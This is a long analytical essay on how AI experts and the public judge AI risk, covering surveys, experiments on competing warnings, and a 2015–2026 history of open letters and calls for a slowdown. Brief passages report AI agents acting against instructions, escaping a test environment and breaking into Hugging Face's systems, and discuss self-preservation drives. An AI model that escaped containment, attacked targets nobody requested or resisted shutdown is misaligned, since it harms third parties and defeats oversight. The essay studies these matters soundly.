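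Many AI scientists who see high benefits in AI also see high risks. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them, along with members of the public, into groups with similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public were positive, while 10% of the scientists and 25% of the public were skeptical.

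### Different expectations or different values

Experts and the public may disagree about AI overall because they expect different things from it, or because they expect the same things but weigh them differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios about the future of AI for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value.

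On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' average for risk was 0.19 and the public's was 0.35. For benefit, the averages were 0.15 and −0.05. Both groups viewed the scenarios negatively overall, but the public did so more strongly (−0.20 against −0.04). The researchers then fitted an equation for each group:

- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

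Benefit therefore counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. This difference in weighing, which Brauner and colleagues emphasize, explains almost none of the gap in overall value. Putting the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −0.20, the same as the public's own score. The experts would probably have rated these futures as low as the public did if they had seen the same risks and benefits.

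This suggests that better evidence about what AI will do could bring the two groups closer together, but it doesn't show that the public is the group that is mistaken. Judgments of usefulness also depend on values, and a manager and a warehouse worker may disagree about how useful a system that speeds up the warehouse is. The expert sample was also small, with 119 people, 77 of them from Germany.

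### What researchers think of the public

In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. This view is close to the deficit model. It is also an odd view for the field to hold, given that many of the same researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on its survey, reached a similar conclusion. Researchers tended to hold a deficit model of the public and wanted people involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after scientists and funders have made the main choices about a technology. Setting priorities is an upstream decision. In the open answers, 5.4% worried most about public misunderstanding of AI and 0.1%, about four people, about the lack of public involvement.

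Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. But two thirds of all respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which means that many researchers accept duties to the public even if they don't want the public to help set the agenda.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. Those who held the tool view were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and to want AGI soon.

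They also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Among people who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

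Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. This applies the deficit model to experts, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also had respondents read a short text, for most of them a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. A few pages can't replace years of study, but the effect would probably have been larger if missing information were the main cause of skepticism.

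Field's survey also had a low response rate, about 10%, and included few safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, so the two clusters overlap.

### Newer surveys and the events of 2026

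The UCL survey and the Delphi study both ended before incidents of AI agents acting against their instructions became a public issue in 2026. Those incidents could have led more researchers to rank loss of control first.

More recent evidence comes mostly from people with a special interest in the subject. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covered 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, five times that of the AI Impacts respondents. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers acknowledge that the group selected itself, and one critic wrote that it represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

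Even this group leaned slightly, on average, towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. But 73% wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state.

Individual researchers have given higher numbers. Klainerman lists three estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates can't be averaged because their periods and conditions differ, and people who speak out may not be typical of their colleagues.

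Self-selection can strongly affect such estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% before it began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' views. A new survey of the whole field would be most useful if it asked every respondent for both a probability and a main worry, so that nobody had to combine answers from different samples.

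### Where the divides lie

Experts and the public disagree most clearly about AI's benefits, a divide that appears in Britain, Germany and the United States. They also seem to disagree about how fast AI should advance. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of AI researchers said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said slower progress would. In a 2026 Pew survey, most Americans said AI was advancing too fast, and hardly any said it was advancing too slowly. The surveys asked different questions in different years, but that probably isn't enough to explain such a large gap.

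Experts and the public are closer on harms, with one important exception. In open-ended answers to Pew, Americans often said they feared losing human abilities and connections. Only 2.3% of researchers in the UCL survey named loss of skills as their main worry, although others may have mentioned relationships in answers that the survey team classed as general effects on society. If researchers as a whole set the priorities, they could easily leave this concern out.

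The main divide over extinction is among experts, with safety leaders giving it a much higher chance than AI researchers in general. The public isn't clearly more skeptical than the experts. In Brauner and colleagues' study, members of the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, while the experts thought it more likely that AI would favor certain groups of people. These two samples' expectations are therefore the reverse of the familiar picture, in which experts fear extinction and the public cares about present harms.

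In McClain and colleagues' study, both experts and the public wanted more control over AI in their own lives and feared that regulation would be too weak. The advice a government gets on priorities would still depend on which experts it asks. Safety leaders would give existential risk a higher priority, while a random sample of AI researchers would list much the same harms as the public but be far more confident that the technology is worth them.

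## Experiments on competing warnings and expert disagreement

The public hears safety leaders warn about extinction and other researchers warn about biased software or lost jobs. Critics of the extinction warnings argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms (the distraction claim). Another common worry is that experts who contradict each other in public will lose people's trust. Both are claims about cause and effect, which experiments can test better than polls can.

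### Whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

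In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a change as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

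| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
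| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential disaster. Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, so fear of such a disaster may also have increased concern about immediate harms.

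The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is bigger than any other change on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, the drop just misses the threshold. Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every harm instead of one picked at random, found no drop. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that it rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of the three ratings of immediate harm. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the drop could still be real in Britain.

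Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, but rated their impact about the same. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people are "much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond the ratings, which don't measure worry directly. The similar impact ratings are also strange, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. A scale that stops at 10 may not let people express the difference.

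A more important limitation is that the control group read nothing about AI, so the experiment shows what happens when people read about extinction in addition to whatever they already know. But a newspaper editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a faulty welfare algorithm, so readers never see the second story. The ratings also can't show which harm people put first, which is what the distraction claim is about. Studies 1 and 2 included a ranking task, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

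### Attention in newsrooms, budgets and parliaments

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because critics who make the claim are often talking about institutions. An extra day of parliamentary hearings on extinction might replace a day on biased software, or a day on something unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer to questions about funding, regulators' attention or institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

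One argument holds that extinction warnings lead to neglect of present harms by making AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype that crowd out work on those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the rise in extinction warnings. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from working on present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but it questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

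An analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023 examined whether extinction warnings had distracted from other AI harms after first becoming big news in spring 2023. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were all higher after that spring than before it. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The Biden administration's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

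In the same analysis, the best evidence for distraction was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms.

This history is weak evidence in either direction. ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so the extinction warnings could have reduced searches for algorithmic bias even if those searches rose overall. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so a grant from August 2023 might reflect priorities from before the warnings. A better test would be to send randomly chosen legislators' offices a briefing on one danger or the other, then track which subjects they raised over the following year.

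### What an observer can infer from disagreement

The second claim, that visible disagreement lowers trust, has some logic behind it. Suppose an observer thinks the experts in a field are equally likely to be all good, each answering a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, or all poor, each answering correctly 60% of the time. The observer doesn't know the answer to the question, and two of the experts give opposite answers.

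1. Two good experts disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.
2. Two poor experts disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.
3. The chance that the experts are good is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%, down from 50%.
4. Had they agreed, it would have been 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.52), or 61%.

The evidence gives this observer good reason to trust the experts less after the dispute. The deficit model would wrongly attribute this loss of trust to ignorance of how science works.

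The calculation assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. If they do, a five-to-five split among ten experts would lower the chance that the field is good from 50% to below 1%. If the ten belong to two camps, and everyone in a camp repeats the same view, the split contains only two independent opinions and the chance is 27% again. AI experts seem closer to the second case. Field's split between experts who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent suggests that many of their answers follow from one underlying disagreement.

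Agreement can mislead in the same way. If all the experts copy a famous colleague, they will agree whether they are good or poor, so the observer should stay at 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the experts are answering the same factual question. But experts who agree on all the facts can still rank risks differently, as in the example of risks A and B, and more skill wouldn't make them agree. If good and poor experts are equally likely to disagree about values, a dispute over values is not evidence about how competent they are, and the chance stays at 50%.

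Outsiders often can't tell whether experts are disagreeing about facts or about values. Suppose an outsider thinks a dispute is equally likely to be about either, and that any two experts disagree about values half the time. Good experts would then disagree 34% of the time overall and poor ones 49%, so after a disagreement the chance that the experts are good would fall only from 50% to 41%. AI experts could therefore limit the damage to their credibility by saying whether they disagree about what will happen or about what matters most.

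In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations to show that people whose independent, unbiased estimates converge tend to be more accurate and more competent. They then ran six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain. In the first two, which Pfänder and colleagues presented in 2024, participants saw fictional advisers predict stock values or choose investments. The more the advisers agreed, the more accurate and competent participants thought they were.

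People can also recognize when agreement isn't independent. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025), participants realized that people voting in public could follow one another to gain social approval, and they preferred the design that the voters had favored in private.

### Conflicting experts in other sciences

Experiments on health, climate and other subjects are less alarming than the calculation. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They separated disagreement among scientists from other kinds of uncertainty, such as error ranges and gaps in knowledge. Disagreement accounted for most of the harmful effects on belief or credibility and never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities never had a harmful effect.

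*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles and found that people who saw scientists disagree became slightly less favorable to the message but didn't find the scientists less credible. Attitudes fell by 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Unlike Gustafson and Rice, the meta-analysis found that technical uncertainty, such as error ranges, also made attitudes slightly less favorable.

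Some individual experiments did find a loss of trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe one in which people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent findings did. The effect was stronger when researchers or evidence conflicted than when one source changed its guidance. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research on a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease, in which people found experts less credible when half asserted the link and half denied it than when all agreed that the matter was uncertain.

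The aluminium result is relevant to AI because specialists who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree on how uncertain it is. Admitting uncertainty seems to do little to reduce trust in them. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with 23 of the studies finding no effect in either direction. Most of those studies used fictional communicators, though, and readers may react differently to a famous scientist they already like or dislike. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with 10,519 people that giving a COVID-19 statistic as a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. An AI researcher who says "between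 1% and 20%" instead of "5%" might therefore lose little trust.

Researchers disagree about whether people's prior beliefs affect how they react to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that prior beliefs affected how much people trusted the facts but not how they reacted to uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, argue that people who already agree with the evidence trust it less when scientists admit uncertainty. If so, people who already fear AI might trust a hedged warning less, while skeptics would find it more honest.

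Who disagrees also matters. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave 320 people 16 short news articles each. In every article, one scientist made a claim and another person called the findings "debatable". Readers trusted the first scientist less when the critic was an expert in the relevant field than when the critic came from another field. Except in a sample of psychology students, readers mostly ignored whether the critic had a financial or personal interest in the outcome. Every article contained a critic, so the experiments can't show how much disagreement itself reduced trust.

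Disputes over AI risk are often the more damaging kind, between people with relevant expertise. If readers of AI news also overlook vested interests, a company scientist's objection could do as much damage as an independent scientist's.

Earlier surveys that van Antwerpen and colleagues cite suggest that people with less education more often attribute disagreement among experts to incompetence, while people with more education point to the complexity of the subject, randomness or expert bias. Only the explanation based on incompetence matches the calculation with good and poor experts.

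### Lessons from climate scientists

Studies of consensus messages test the same inference from the other direction, by telling people that experts agree. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, people rated their own belief and the skill and bias of scientists on each side.

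In the control group of 847 people, each extra percentage point of consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from 50% to 97% consensus would add about 11 points to belief, 7 to perceived skill and 5 to perceived bias.

People trust agreement less when they suspect collusion. The calculation with good and poor experts leaves this out because it assumes that everyone is honest. Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, point out that a credible source needs both honesty and expertise. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which stronger consensus increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people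 who didn't. Agreement among AI experts could likewise reduce support for a policy among people who suspect that the experts all work for the same few companies.

People also seem to learn about scientists more slowly than the calculation suggests. In the calculation, the chance that two experts are good is 27% if they disagree and 61% if they agree, a difference of 34 points. In the experiment, going from an even split to 99% agreement raised perceived skill by only about 7 points. This comparison is rough because the scales differ. Americans already had strong opinions about climate scientists, and they may have fewer about AI researchers.

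Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in people's opinions of scientists explain about 45% of the total effect of consensus on belief. The share was 40% and 9% in two other samples, so its size is very uncertain. They also report that 54% of people lowered their belief when consensus rose from 97% to 99%. This is weak evidence of a backlash against near-unanimity, because people's answers vary a little at random, and about half would fall even if such a small increase had no effect.

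The other 1,698 participants also read one of two short texts. One, on the long history of climate science, raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 2.1 points and belief in climate change by 2.4 points. The other, on institutional checks on bias, probably raised perceived skill by a similar amount but did little to reduce perceived bias. AI safety research is much younger than climate science, so its researchers would have less history to point to.

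### Missing experiments on AI experts

No published experiment seems to have varied how much AI experts disagree and then measured trust in them. The closest work is on trust in the technology itself. For example, in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans information about advances in AI and measured how this affected their trust in AI.

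In polls, AI scientists' overall rating hardly changed between early 2024 and early 2025, although the dispute over extinction was public throughout. But the dispute could have lowered their rating before the first survey.

An experiment could fill this gap by randomly assigning people to read one of four articles about the same AI researchers:

- The researchers agree that a disaster is likely.
- They disagree about how likely it is.
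- They agree about the likelihood but disagree about whether it matters more than present harms.
- They agree that nobody knows.

If people reason like the observer in the calculation, the second article should lower their opinion of the researchers' competence more than the third does. If the two articles lower it equally, people probably treat any public argument as a sign of incompetence, and explaining that a dispute is about values won't protect experts' reputations.

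### A talk at Harvard

A warning can also change minds when an audience hears it at length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

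About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

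Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits Field's finding that a short text barely changed the views of people with AI training, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

The event had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of spending an hour with worried people. Attendees may also have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker wanted to hear, although the survey was anonymous. They had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise (it reached 96%). Nobody asked them about present harms, so the results don't test the distraction claim.

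### Which warnings move people to act

People can accept a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages Americans thought would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and showed them to 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, so they saw each message about three times on average.

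Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Unlike ratings, this method prevents people from calling every message compelling. But it shows only relative appeal, so the least popular message might still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could change its average considerably. A badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been neutral.

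The experiment also recorded what people said would move them, without requiring them to sign or send anything. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People may therefore find jobs the most compelling theme but still not act on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak results for existential risk: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Their experiment didn't test these explanations. They also note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI chatbots. This suggests that a vivid present harm can create interest in regulation, but many other things could have affected searches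 that month.

All four researchers worked for organizations involved in advocacy, campaigning or policy. The experiment also took place before rogue AI agents became major news in 2026, and warnings about loss of control might do better now that people have real incidents to picture. An independent team could repeat the test and count actual petition signatures. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their outcomes, so this is practical.

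Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, but they recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children because public pressure over those subjects could lead to rules that reduce that risk too. This reverses the distraction claim, since concern about present harms would help the people who fear extinction. The strategy works only if the same rules address both present harms and extinction. An independent safety test for new models might catch both a system that harms children and one that resists human control, but retraining truck drivers would do nothing to prevent extinction. If campaigners recruit people over jobs and then use their support to campaign on extinction, the campaigners are still setting the public's priorities.

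## The dispute among AI experts as it played out in public, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and the AI researcher Yann LeCun signed the same open letter about AI. By September 2026, Musk and Hassabis were backing a slower pace of development, Huang was advising companies to move as fast as they could, and LeCun was mocking the warnings. The years in between are a long record of how AI experts gain and lose standing, though events are much harder to interpret than an experiment.

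### A letter that almost everyone could sign

The Future of Life Institute released the letter on January 11, a week after its conference in Puerto Rico (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). The text doesn't mention extinction (Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Its signatories wanted more research on making AI safe and useful, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their list of priorities began with short-term subjects such as AI's economic effects.

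The signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thomas Dietterich, then president of the field's main professional association. People who ran university departments and company laboratories now supported a concern that had belonged mostly to a small group. Four days later Musk announced his $10 million for research grants, according to a report at the time by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

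The signatories could agree without having to stop building anything or say whether extinction mattered more than unemployment. The disputes began later, when the letters included greater demands.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed a government moratorium if companies wouldn't stop by themselves. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but no major laboratory paused.

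The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imagined "digital minds" while ignoring exploited workers, mass data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with the letter that decisions about AI shouldn't be left to unelected technology leaders, but didn't want to leave them to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

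Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms was slightly too strong. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and they recommended watermarks to identify synthetic media, a measure the four authors had themselves proposed. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The organizers also lost credibility through carelessness. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that several signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying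 new signatures.

Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and an ally of the cause, wrote in 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling models that act or deceive coherently by studying models that couldn't yet do either.

The extinction statement of May 2023 avoided some of these problems because it was one sentence long and made no specific demands. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, along with Sam Altman and Hassabis. The company leaders' signatures drew attention but also made it easier to suspect a commercial motive.

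*Nature* replied in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors thought that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one, and allowed a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate. A prestigious scientific journal had therefore sided against some of the most decorated scientists in the field, so readers who wanted to defer to science could have picked either side.

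### Governments take up safety, then rename it

The British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm from AI. The summit gave safety researchers a level of access to ministers that they had rarely had before. More than a hundred civil society groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the organizers had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI.

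This official attention to safety didn't last. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

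Neither group of experts gained much from this. Safety researchers kept their institutes, but the institutes lost the word "safety" from their names, and Britain stated in writing that its institute would not focus on one of the ethics researchers' main subjects. Politicians may have changed course because the United States had a new president and governments wanted AI investment, rather than because the safety community had discredited itself through exaggeration.

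### Making the public's support a condition

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, in October 2025, gave the public a formal role. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, until there was both broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

The first 50,000 signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. The Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

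Neither condition came with a way to tell whether it had been met. A consensus might never form if it required both LeCun and Hinton to agree, but it might form quickly if fewer experts counted. "Buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, and these could give different answers. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited poll results in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". If respondents saw the words "fast, unregulated", the 5% figure is weak evidence of how many would accept fast development with rules.

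### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Pressure for a slower pace then came from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together (Quartz, 2026). They thought AI systems might soon design their own successors without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

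On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a supporter called it the most important open letter in years and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

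Then OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its work on new models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

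Amodei's essay followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down, which were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He thought a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

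1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, expressed support. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg were opposed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) collected other reactions, including that of President Trump, who phoned Huang on stage and called the growing concern about AI a "hoax".

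Amodei also wrote that society must have a say and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation, but his three steps give the public a role only through governments. Musk wanted a smaller role for government officials too. He doubted that those without deep technical understanding could judge whether a model was ready for release, and preferred to let competitors examine it for a week or two.

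### Warnings that might serve a company

Critics' first charge against those who warn that AI could destroy humanity is that they have a commercial motive. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth enormous investment. Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

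The timing of Anthropic's proposal fits the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the proposal appeared days after the company, valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI said it would hold off on its own share sale that year while it continued its safety efforts, which is hard to explain if warnings were only a way to raise the share price. The investor Michael Burry saw a commercial motive there too, calling the campaign self-serving and suggesting that it could hide slowing growth. Timing can't show whether the warnings are marketing if both a share sale and its postponement count as proof of a commercial motive.

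What companies do is hard to interpret too, because of the situation they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described executives who wanted a slowdown but felt that none of them could brake alone. Suppose each of two companies values the possible outcomes like this:

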